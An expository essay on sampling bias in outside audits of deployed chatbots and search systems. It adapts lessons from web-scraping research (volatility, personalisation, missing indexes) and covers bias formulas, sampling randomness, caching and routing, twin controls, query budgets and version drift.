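# Sampling bias in automated audits of deployed AI systems: what carries over from web scraping

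## Three sources of bias in web-scraped data

An auditor studies a deployed AI system from outside by sending queries to a chatbot, search engine or video recommender that the public already uses, recording the answers, and inferring from them how the system behaves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) uses a definition from Metaxa and colleagues, in which the auditor works by "repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm" whose code and data the owner keeps from the public. The auditor has only the answers to go on, so the findings depend a good deal on which answers the audit happens to collect.

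In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study, a social science method, to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names like Emily and Lakisha to see whether the name made a difference. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to the algorithms of internet platforms. They doubted that a few manual tests would find much, because one odd result can have many causes, several variables may matter at once, and a personalised platform shows different things to different people. An auditor therefore needs many tests, which in practice means using a script to send queries and store the results. In what Sandvig and colleagues call a scraping audit, the script issues requests without trying to behave like a user. In a sock puppet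 audit, it impersonates users, usually through false accounts.

Scraping, the automated downloading of web content, became auditors' usual method. Bandy's review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) found scraping in 30 of 62 audits and sock puppets in 12. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the vast majority of empirical work on platform algorithms still infers their behaviour from outputs rather than from code.

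The case for scripts is much the same with chatbots. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus serves speakers of different English dialects equally well. They had no programmatic access to Rufus, so they entered 720 distinct prompts by hand in the mobile app. They could ask each question only once because Rufus gave the same reply every time. Many chatbots vary their replies, so each prompt has to be repeated several times. Harvey and colleagues note that querying by program is faster, probably cheaper, and allows a larger set of prompts.

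A script can collect many answers, but they may not resemble the ones the auditor wants to know about. Researchers who scrape websites have thought about this problem for longer than those who query chatbots.

### Populations, frames and bias

The terms used here come from survey research. The target population is everything a researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every product in an online shop or every conversation people have with a chatbot. The sampling frame is the list or procedure from which the researcher draws the cases to study. A population register is a complete list of the population, such as a national register of residents. A researcher who has one can use it as the frame and draw from it at random, so that each member has the same chance of selection.

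Even a random sample differs from its population by chance. These errors fall on both sides of the true value and average out as the sample grows, though halving the typical error takes four times as many cases. Systematic error does not shrink with sample size. Suppose a shop lists 1,000 products, half of them good and half poor, and a scraper reaches 80 per cent of the good ones but only 40 per cent of the poor ones. It collects 400 good products and 200 poor ones, so two-thirds of the shop's products appear to be good. With a million products and the same rates of success, the estimate would still be two-thirds, with a much smaller margin of error, even though the true share is half.

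Sampling bias is this kind of systematic error, and it arises because some members of the population are more likely than others to enter the sample. It distorts results only to the extent that the chance of inclusion is correlated with what the researcher is measuring. Researchers can correct for it if they know the chances of inclusion, but a scraper's operator seldom does. Dividing the 400 good products by their 0.8 chance of inclusion and the 200 poor ones by their 0.4 chance gives the true count of 500 each.

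*Should we trust web scraped data?* (Foerderer, 2023), a working paper from the Technical University of Munich, explains why units on the web have unequal chances of being sampled. Foerderer divides scraping into two steps. In indexing, the researcher lists the units of the population with the web address of each; a shop's product catalogue can serve as this list. In fetching, the scraper downloads the page at every address, and the researcher then removes irrelevant content and faulty entries to produce the sample. Both steps can introduce bias, which Foerderer traces to three properties of web content: it is volatile, it is personalised, and often nobody outside the company has a list of it. He tested each on a real website but named none of the sites.

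### Volatility

Volatility means that content changes or disappears between its creation and its collection. A scraper can collect only what is still online when it arrives, so the longer content stays up, the more likely it is to enter the sample. A post that a moderator deletes within an hour will almost certainly be missed. Statisticians call this length bias or survival bias.

Foerderer's test used data from a question-and-answer site similar to Stack Overflow or Quora, where users post answers and vote on them, and moderators delete answers that are superficial or break the rules. The operator gave him its record of every answer posted between 1 and 14 June 2023, with the exact times each went up and came down. He used these times to calculate what a scraper would have found after delays ranging from ten minutes to fourteen days. A scraper that collected each answer ten minutes after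 it was posted would have missed 2.1 per cent of them, and one that waited eight hours would have missed 5.4 per cent. The answers still online were longer and better rated than the full set, perhaps because moderators had quickly deleted the weak ones or the users who posted them had withdrawn them.

These losses are small, which limits how far they can shift an average. With 5.4 per cent of answers missing, the average rating in the sample moves by 5.4 per cent of the gap between the surviving and deleted answers. Foerderer describes the surviving answers as much better rated, so the deleted ones must have been far worse, which is plausible on a moderated site. The losses would distort a study of the deleted answers far more, for instance one about spam or abuse, because they remove the very material it needs. Because Foerderer worked from the database, his figures measure only the effect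 of answers disappearing. A live scraper can also break when pages are redesigned, and the delay grows while the researcher repairs it.

The direction of the bias depends on why content disappears. Moderators remove bad answers, so scraped answers look too good. Advertisements for flats have the opposite bias, because the best flats are rented soonest and agents take down their advertisements, leaving the flats nobody wanted for a later scrape. On a site that publishes historical economic statistics, hardly anything disappears. Foerderer also cites Timoneda (2018), who found that 2 to 2.5 per cent of politically charged tweets were gone within 15 minutes, a rate close to that of the question-and-answer site.

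### Personalisation

Websites use information about each visitor to decide what to display. The request header names the browser, operating system and preferred language, and the IP address indicates a rough location. Cookies and user accounts add a history of visits and purchases. Websites also tailor what they display to a scraper, so its sample is biased towards what they would show a visitor with the same browser and location.

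Foerderer ran this test on a live video platform similar to YouTube. He set his benchmark scraper to appear as an English-language Chrome browser in Los Angeles. Five other scrapers each differed from it in one setting: one used Safari, one used Spanish, and three sent their requests from New York City, Houston and Miami. All six entered the same six popular search terms (such as "music" and "comedy") at the same moment, so timing could not explain any difference in results. The Safari scraper found only 70.3 per cent of the videos that the benchmark found. The overlap was 73.7 per cent for the Spanish scraper and between 61.8 and 69.2 per cent for the three other cities. The videos that the Safari and Miami scrapers received were also shorter and had fewer views than the benchmark's.

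Surprisingly, using Safari mattered about as much as using Spanish. One possible explanation is that neither setting accounts for the whole difference. None of the five profiles repeated the benchmark's settings, and two identical visitors to a large video site may well get somewhat different results at the same moment. A second scraper identical to the benchmark (a twin control) would have shown how much of the 29.7 per cent that Safari missed was ordinary fluctuation. Foerderer also had no complete list of videos for this comparison, so he could show that the scrapers collected different results but not which of them had the fairest sample.

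Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond time delays*, studied real visitors instead of invented profiles. German volunteers installed a browser extension that saved web pages as they appeared on screen. A server scraped the same addresses almost immediately and again after 30, 60 and 90 days. The researchers compared the saved and scraped pages for 34,108 visits to news articles by 412 people. Even the immediate scrape missed about 33.8 per cent of what the volunteers had seen. Waiting 90 days raised the loss by about 6.5 percentage points, mostly in the first month.

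Ulloa and colleagues identify paywalls and other pages that require some action from the visitor as the most important cause of these differences. A subscriber receives the full article, while a server receives only a prompt to subscribe. This isn't personalisation in the usual sense, but the content still depends on who requests the page, and for these articles that mattered about five times as much as a three-month delay. The researchers chose news articles as a cautious test because publishers rarely delete or rewrite them. The differences would probably be larger on a social media feed, where both the selection of posts and the posts themselves keep changing.

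### The missing index

Many websites never display all their content. A shop may not want competitors to copy its catalogue, or may not want to overwhelm its customers, and some sites are too large to list in a reasonable time. Researchers can instead collect whatever a site returns for a marker, such as a keyword, hashtag or category, but this misses everything that lacks the marker. They can also start from one page and follow links to others, but this misses everything that no chain of links connects to the starting page. Following links also favours pages that many others link to, particularly if the site blocks the scraper before it has finished.

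Foerderer measured the loss against a complete list, dated 1 June 2023, from the owner of an online shop for computer games. The target population was the shop's racing games. He ran three scrapers in parallel that differed only in how they built their index. One took the list of the 250 best-selling games. Another searched the shop for the word "racing". The third started from the most purchased racing game and followed the shop's recommendations of similar games. None of them found the whole population. The keyword search missed 46.0 per cent of the racing games, and following recommendations missed 77.4 per cent. The games they found had better ratings and more reviews than racing games in general, so a researcher relying on them would have overestimated how satisfied players were.

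This is the best supported of his three results, because he could compare each sample with the whole population. It is also the largest loss by a wide margin, but the tests took place on different sites, and a scraper might have found more games in a shop with a better search function. The bias towards popular games probably does generalise, because recommendations lead to games that people already play, and a scraper that follows them will rarely reach an obscure one.

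### Foerderer's remedies, and the data he leaves out

To address volatility, Foerderer recommends a pilot test in which the researcher collects the addresses of some brand-new units and checks at regular intervals which of them still exist. If they vanish quickly, the researcher can scrape more often or have a monitor start the scraper whenever the site changes. The pilot also shows which kinds of unit disappear fastest, and the researcher can then give the remaining units of those kinds more weight, using a method Foerderer takes from Marconi (2022). Weighting cannot correct for the loss of a kind of unit if every example disappears before the scraper first runs.

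Researchers can detect personalisation by scraping the same site under several profiles and comparing the results, as Foerderer did. They can reduce it by rotating the scraper's browser and IP address so that the site does not build up a history of a single visitor. The result is an average over the profiles the researcher chose, which may not resemble the site's actual visitors. Foerderer also suggests that researchers report the profile they used, which takes little effort and lets others repeat the work.

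Where no index exists, a researcher would first ask the website's owner for one. Failing that, the researcher can sometimes guess it. For example, if every product page has a nine-digit number in its address, a script can try the numbers. Otherwise, the researcher can compare the sample with totals that someone else has published or that the owner will disclose. This can reveal that the sample is incomplete, but it will not supply the missing units. Huang and Lam (2025) point out in *PRITES* that even a long list of addresses is not necessarily a register of the population.

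In a footnote, Foerderer excludes data collected through application programming interfaces (APIs) because the collection process is different. An API lets software query a provider's system directly and receive structured replies without loading a web page. Huang and Lam treat API queries and scraped pages together, since both consist of requests to a server and its responses. Their approach seems better for questions of sampling, because a provider that answers through an API still determines what the researcher gets. BioMed Central's *Twitter's tampered samples* (2019) made this complaint about the samples of tweets that Twitter supplied to researchers, who had to trust that the samples were sound.

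The exclusion matters a good deal for chatbots. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that researchers often gather evidence about these systems through APIs, although more than 900 million people a week use ChatGPT, mostly through its website and apps. Chatbots also differ from the sites Foerderer studied, which store content that a scraper can copy. A chatbot generates its answer when it receives the question, and several separate components contribute to that answer.

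### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The central part is the model, a large language model that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Training sets its weights, the many numbers those predictions depend on. The software usually picks each fragment with some randomness from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers.

Companies revise their models often, so an auditor has to know which version produced an answer. A snapshot is one fixed version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a name that may point to different snapshots at different times. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page, the alias chat-latest points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and the company regularly replaces the snapshot behind it. OpenAI's *Changelog* records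 the release of chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A script that sent questions to the alias from June to mid-October would therefore have tested four snapshots under one name.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer names are moving pointers. According to the same page, a snapshot's weights stay fixed, but the company may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the procedure that picks each next word. These changes occasionally alter the model's observable behaviour slightly.

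The operator of a chatbot places a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions that the user normally does not see. It may set the chatbot's tone, confine it to certain subjects or tell it when to refuse. Some companies publish theirs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, links to the system prompt that the model uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps. Many chatbots also have tools such as web search, and a memory that carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. Operators who build on another company's model add other parts. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot Khanmigo, which Harvey and colleagues discuss, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo but passed numerical problems to a calculator, so an auditor who tested GPT-4 Turbo alone would have learnt little about Khanmigo's arithmetic.

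The access surface is the route by which a question reaches the deployed system. Ordinary users go through the chat app, on the company's website or in its phone and computer applications, where the system prompt, memory and tools are normally in place. Developers and most auditors use the API, where a default request carries no hidden system prompt from the app and no memory of a user, and where the auditor can choose a version by name. The app's menu also offers names, but they are less specific. To compare the two routes, Wang and colleagues paired the app's "GPT 5.3 Instant" with the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest and its "GPT 5.4 Thinking" with the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. They call the matching approximate because companies do not generally disclose which exact version produced an answer in the app.

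Companies also manage the app and the API separately. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on 27 June and o3 on 26 August, with no change to the API. An auditor could therefore keep querying o3 through the API after ChatGPT users had lost access to it. Within the app, the model a user selects may not be the one that answers. From March 2026, paying users who selected GPT-5.4 Thinking and reached their usage limit could get their next answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

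## What an audit of a chatbot samples

Because a chatbot generates each answer on request, an auditor who types in a user's question gets a new answer that no user saw. The answers users received are in their accounts and on the company's servers, which an outside auditor cannot access.

Sampling bias arises differently in a chatbot audit than in web scraping. An auditor can nearly always get an answer from a chatbot, but may ask a question that people rarely ask and may use an account with no history. Because nobody can list the answers in advance, the auditor has to consider the circumstances in which people ask questions.

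### The audited population

Every exchange with a chatbot involves a user, a prompt, an access surface, a version of the system and any context the system adds, such as memories of earlier conversations. One combination of these can be called a situation. The same situation can produce different answers because the software picks its words partly at random. The population that an audit samples is therefore a probability distribution over situations and answers. How common each situation is depends on people's habits, and how likely each answer is in that situation depends on the system.

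An auditor usually wants to know how often a chatbot's answers have some property, such as containing a false statement about an election. Let r be the probability that an answer given in a particular situation has the property. That frequency is E[r], the average of r over real use, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs.

This average describes the system's tendencies. The share of false statements in the answers users received could differ from it slightly by chance, but over many millions of conversations the difference is negligible. The auditor's definition of real use matters much more. Last month's conversations in Germany and this year's conversations worldwide are different populations and can have different averages, even if the system's behavior in any given situation stays the same.

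### The bias formula

An audit will include some situations more often than real use does and others less often. Let w be the factor by which the audit over- or under-represents a situation. If w is 2, the situation has twice the share of the audit that it has of real use, and if w is 0 the audit never includes it. Apart from chance, the audit will then report the weighted average E[wr]/E[w], where E again means an average over real use. Dividing by E[w] allows for an auditor who knows only the relative sizes of the factors. The bias is the reported average minus the true one:

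bias = E[wr]/E[w] − E[r] = (E[wr] − E[w]E[r])/E[w] = Cov(w, r)/E[w]

The last step uses the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive when the over-represented situations tend to have high rates and negative when they tend to have low ones. If w and r are uncorrelated, the bias is zero. For example, an audit with far too many questions about cooking still gives the right rate of false statements if answers about cooking are false as often as the rest.

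*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same formula for surveys that people choose to join, but replaces w with each person's probability of taking part.

Suppose a chatbot makes a certain kind of error in 1 per cent of its answers to fresh accounts and in 4 per cent of its answers to accounts with long histories, which make up 70 per cent of use. The true rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 per cent, but an auditor who opens new accounts for the audit will report 1 per cent. In the formula, w is 1 for fresh accounts and 0 for the others, so E[w] is 0.3 and E[wr] is 0.3 per cent. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.3 × 3.1 = −0.63 percentage points, and dividing by 0.3 gives a bias of −2.1 points. When an audit leaves out one group entirely, the bias can also be calculated by subtracting the missing group's rate from the sampled group's rate and multiplying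 by the missing group's share, as Bethlehem does for people without internet access. Here that gives 0.7 × (1 − 4) = −2.1 points.

The 70 per cent figure is a share of interactions. If heavy users hold most of the conversations, accounts with long histories might be only 30 per cent of all accounts, and the average account would then have an error rate of 1.9 per cent. The average over interactions and the average over accounts are both correct, so an audit should state which one it estimates. The error rate meant here is the average over interactions.

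Weighting could not correct the 1 per cent, because the audit contains no answers from the other group. An auditor who sent half the queries from each kind of account would find a raw rate of 2.5 per cent, and could recover the 3.1 per cent by weighting the two groups by 0.3 and 0.7. This requires knowing each group's share, which usually only the company knows.

An estimate from a million fresh-account queries would still be 2.1 points too low. A hundred queries drawn at random from real use would usually come closer to the truth, with a standard error (typical chance error) of 1.7 points. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

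Meng shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities: the correlation between a unit's value and whether the sample includes it, the standard deviation of the values, and √((N − n)/n), where N is the population size and n the sample size. Because N is so large on the web, even a tiny correlation can produce a serious error. The identity suits scraped data, which are part of the population they describe. The answers an auditor collects were never among those that users received, so the covariance formula is more natural for chatbots.

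Election polls show the same effect in practice. According to Bethlehem, three polls of self-selected web panels taken the day before the 2006 Dutch election missed each party's seat count by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats, even after weighting. A survey that drew about 2,600 people at random from the population register missed by 0.36 seats. One of the web polls had 2,500 respondents, so sample size can't explain the gap, but the random survey also interviewed people face to face, which may have contributed.

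### Why repeated queries are a random sample

Unlike a scraper, an auditor can get a random sample by repeating the same request. If the auditor sends a query a hundred times with the prompt, context, surface and version fixed, the hundred answers are a random sample of those the situation can produce, because the software draws each one with the same probabilities it would use for a real user in that situation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that an auditor who sends a prompt receives a sample from the system's distribution of answers. Downloading a web page a hundred times gives only a hundred copies of it and no information about the pages the scraper missed.

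The missing index, which caused the largest losses in Foerderer's tests, remains a problem when sampling prompts and the people who send them, but not when sampling answers to a given prompt.

Most of the randomness comes from temperature sampling. For each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), the model computes a score z. The software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

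P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the percentage approaches 100.

An auditor who can choose the temperature may set it to zero for tidier results, but this changes the population being sampled. Suppose users receive answers at a higher temperature, and 4 per cent of their answers to some question contain a false statement. At zero, the model gives little except its most likely wording, so the auditor will probably never see the false statement. In a few cases the most likely wording is the false one, and the auditor will then see it nearly every time.

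### Chance variation from the servers

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

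The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its chips split up and order the sums. The model's scores therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the system. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

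When the engineers rewrote the chip-level programs so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new method and 26 with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models on one's own machines, but an auditor of a company's chatbot cannot turn such an option on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the answers considerably, especially with reasoning models.

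Rounding noise matters little for most audits. The answers users receive contain it too, so it is part of the population being sampled, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour false statements over true ones. Chauvin and colleagues report that at temperatures above zero, random token sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. Rounding is mainly a problem for auditors who expect identical answers at temperature zero and take any difference to mean the company has changed the model.

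### Carry-over, caching and hidden routing

Repeated queries are a random sample only if the situation stays the same and the software makes a fresh draw each time. An earlier query can change the situation by affecting the context of the next one. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, found this when they audited Google in 2012 and 2013. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters also returned results about Hawaii. The effect disappeared when searches were ten minutes apart, so they left eleven minutes between searches. With a chatbot, the earlier exchange stays in the context for the whole conversation, and a memory feature can carry it into the next one. Each repeat therefore needs a new conversation, and the auditor has to keep the audit's questions out of the memory.

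Caching violates the second condition. A company can save money by storing an answer and sending it again when the same request arrives, so ten repeats of a prompt may return ten copies of a single draw. This doesn't bias the average over many prompts, because the stored answer was itself a random draw, but an auditor who counts the copies as ten separate answers will overstate the precision of the result. Word-for-word repetition of long answers suggests caching, though it has other explanations. Amazon's Rufus gave the same reply every time when Harvey and colleagues tested it, but a temperature near zero could also have caused that. Some servers store only the calculations for the opening part of a prompt, which doesn't cause this problem because the software still draws the words of each answer afresh.

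In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran each programming problem five times on each of 16 models. They acknowledge that caching, or a gradual change in how the company runs the model, would violate their assumption that the runs were independent. They didn't test for either, and because they sent the requests in bulk jobs, they couldn't know the order in which the company processed them.

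Hidden routing is more dangerous because it can bias the average. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider might switch to a lighter model at busy times or serve different variants depending on the query. If the router chose at random for every request, the auditor would sample the same mixture of models that users get. If its choice depends on the time of day, an audit that runs at night samples only what people get at night. The hour is then part of the situation, with w equal to zero for the busy hours, and spreading the queries over the day in proportion to real use removes the bias.

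Routing can also depend on the account, including how much it has been used. ChatGPT could switch subscribers to a smaller model once they reached their usage limit, so an account that sends the same prompt hundreds of times may end up testing a different model from the one it started with. Hannák and colleagues found unexpected routing by comparing machines that should have been equivalent. They rented 22 machines in one Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine received British search results, probably because Google had the wrong location for their addresses. An auditor using only one of those nine machines would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

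The claim about random sampling therefore holds only when the route is fixed or random, the context is clean, and the software generates each answer anew. Auditors can arrange a clean context themselves, but they can only look for signs that the other two conditions are met.

### Twin controls

Auditors often want to compare two kinds of user as well as estimate an average. If two accounts get different answers, the system may be treating them differently, or the difference may be due to chance. To measure how much answers differ by chance alone, auditors can use a twin control, which is a second identical query sent at the same moment.

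Hannák and colleagues built their audit around such controls. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had each run 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. The server also sent each query from two nearly new accounts at the same time. Any difference between those two accounts' results had to be noise, caused for instance by the company testing different versions of its results page. The researchers subtracted this noise from the difference between the real users' results and those of the new accounts. They attributed the remainder, 11.7 per cent of results on Google and 15.8 per cent on Bing, to personalisation.

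They then created sets of accounts that differed in a single feature and duplicated one account in each set. The test of gender, for instance, used one male account, one marked "other" and two female ones. In a pilot, two identical browsers received almost exactly the same links, but often in a different order. Without the duplicate account, the researchers could easily have mistaken this reordering for personalisation.

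Foerderer doesn't describe running a duplicate browser as a control in his video test, so chance may explain part of the gap he found between Safari and Chrome. When Hannák and colleagues compared browsers on Google and Bing, Safari's results differed from Chrome's no more than two Chrome browsers' results differed from each other. Foerderer may still have found a real difference, since a video site in 2023 may well treat browsers differently than a search engine did a decade earlier.

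Subtracting the noise works well for search results because they are fairly stable, but it can fail with chatbots. Suppose the control account gets an answer with some property half the time and the test account gets one 90 per cent of the time. Two control answers will disagree half the time, and so will a test answer and a control answer, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The subtraction therefore gives zero, although the rates differ by 40 percentage points. If the rates are r_t for the test account and r_c for the control, the subtraction gives (r_t − r_c)(1 − 2r_c), which can be negative even when the test account has the higher rate.

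For chatbots, it is better to repeat the queries and compare the two rates directly. The twin account is still useful because the rates for two identical accounts should differ only as much as random sampling predicts. A larger gap suggests that the company is routing the accounts differently or has placed them in different experiments.

### More prompts or more repeats

A limited budget of queries forces a choice between asking many prompts once and asking fewer prompts several times. Suppose the auditor draws m prompts at random from the population and asks each one k times. Each prompt has its own rate r, and these rates vary from prompt to prompt with variance σ_b². The answers to a single prompt also vary around its rate, with an average variance of σ_w². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these the data variance and the prediction variance. Averaging k answers divides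 the second by k, and averaging over m independent prompts divides everything by m. The variance of the audit's overall average is therefore

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

and its square root is the standard error. Repeats reduce only the second term, while additional prompts reduce both. With σ_b² = 0.04 and σ_w² = 0.12, which would fit a property found in a fifth of all answers, 2,000 queries give the following standard errors:

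| Prompts | Times each is asked | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 |

With only 200 prompts, even unlimited repeats couldn't bring the error below 1.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point with an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Asking each prompt twice reduces the variance by a third and asking six times by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

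A common mistake is to treat 2,000 answers to 200 prompts as independent. The auditor would then report an error of 0.9 points when the true figure is 1.6. Zhou and colleagues measured the consequences on programming problems. On average, their models succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on 79.7 per cent of problems. Pooling the runs made the error margins about half as wide as they should have been for a conclusion about new problems. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models were statistically indistinguishable. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margins by only 14 per cent for the typical model. However, they ran the models at a low temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more with a chatbot whose answers vary more.

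Repeating prompts makes more sense when they are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of answers per prompt as √(σ_w²c_p/(σ_b²c_g)), where c_p is the cost of a new prompt and c_g the cost of one answer. With the variances above and prompts that cost ten times as much as answers, the formula gives between five and six. If only the answers cost money, the auditor should run most prompts once but still repeat some, because the auditor cannot tell from single answers how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from chance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each prompt.

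Sometimes the chosen prompts are the whole population, for example when an auditor wants to know how a chatbot handles the 200 questions on an official voter information page. The first term is then zero, because there are no other prompts to generalise to. Asking each question ten times would give a standard error of 0.8 points, and more repeats would reduce it further.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is rarely true of prompts generated from templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with mathematics problems that came in many versions with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Error margins that ignored the templates stayed about as wide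 as before, so margins meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 51 per cent of the time.

A standard correction from survey research multiplies the variance by 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where v is the number of versions of each template and ρ is the share of the variation in success rates that lies between templates. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of questions. At that value, the correction makes the margins for ten templates 2.8 times as wide. The corrected margins contained the true score at least 93 per cent of the time.

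## Version drift and how it differs from disappearing web pages

Version drift is a change over time in how a system behaves under an unchanged name. As with the volatility of web pages, an auditor who arrives late cannot collect what was there earlier. But the loss follows a different pattern, and most remedies for scraped data do not address it.

On Foerderer's question-and-answer site, a slow scraper missed the deleted answers, so its sample made the site's answers look better than they were. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, every answer the old model could have given becomes unobtainable at once. This loss doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, so there is no survival bias. An auditor who queries the chatbot the day before or the day after the replacement gets a fair sample of the system running that day. The error comes from treating that sample as evidence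 about the other system. Faster collection helps capture posts before they are deleted, but it can't recover answers from a model that has already been replaced.

Old answers often survive after a model is withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI. A researcher who collects conversations from volunteers may therefore find two models' answers in a single conversation. However, saved answers cover only the questions people asked at the time. A researcher can search an archived web page for something nobody cared about when it was saved, but cannot ask a new question of a chatbot that no longer runs.

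The exception is a model that the company still offers as a snapshot. OpenAI sorts the models in its API into active, deprecated (still working, but with retirement announced) and shut down. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, the snapshot from GPT-5's launch. Auditors will have had 16 months to repeat earlier work with it, but the snapshot does not include the system prompt, router and search tool that surrounded the model in ChatGPT in August 2025.

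### What can change under one name

Retraining changes a model's weights, but the model can keep the same name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT over the next year, all under that name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A company can also edit the system prompt without changing the weights, as OpenAI did on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It can adjust the filters, which are separate programs that check messages and answers and may block them, or it can change a setting. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, and unintentionally cut the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting on 4 February and published a release note about the mistake the same day. For 25 days, anyone who tested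 Extended thinking got less reasoning than the label implied.

Changing a model's settings can also expose an earlier change to its weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, even one trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave answers that looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so it may not resemble drift from ordinary updates. But if a company made such a model reason less, an auditor would see its behaviour change that day and could easily conclude that the weights had changed then too.

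Routing determines which model answers. ChatGPT's router used to send messages that showed acute distress to a reasoning model. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would instead send them to a retrained GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. This replaced the system under study for any audit of how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, but users asking for recipes would hardly have noticed the change. Routers can also fail. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" because its automatic switcher had failed for part of the previous day.

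A chatbot that searches the web can change without any action by the company. If a newspaper corrects an article or a site takes down a page, the next answer that relies on it may be different. The volatility Foerderer describes can therefore cause version drift too. A model snapshot can't prevent this, because the page is outside the model, but an auditor who saves the pages an answer cites can later check whether they have changed.

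### One update, three errors

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 per cent of a certain kind of question for the first 10 days of a 30-day month. The company then updates it, and it refuses 60 per cent for the other 20 days. If people ask the same number of these questions every day, the refusal rate for the month is (10 × 20 + 20 × 60)/30 = 46.7 per cent.

An auditor who sends 500 questions on day 5 will report about 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of 3.5 points either way. This estimate is correct for day 5 but 26.7 points too low for the month, and it stops being correct on day 11. In the bias formula, the date is part of the situation, and w is zero for every day except the fifth. The margin reflects only chance variation in the answers collected that day, so it does not include the 26.7-point error.

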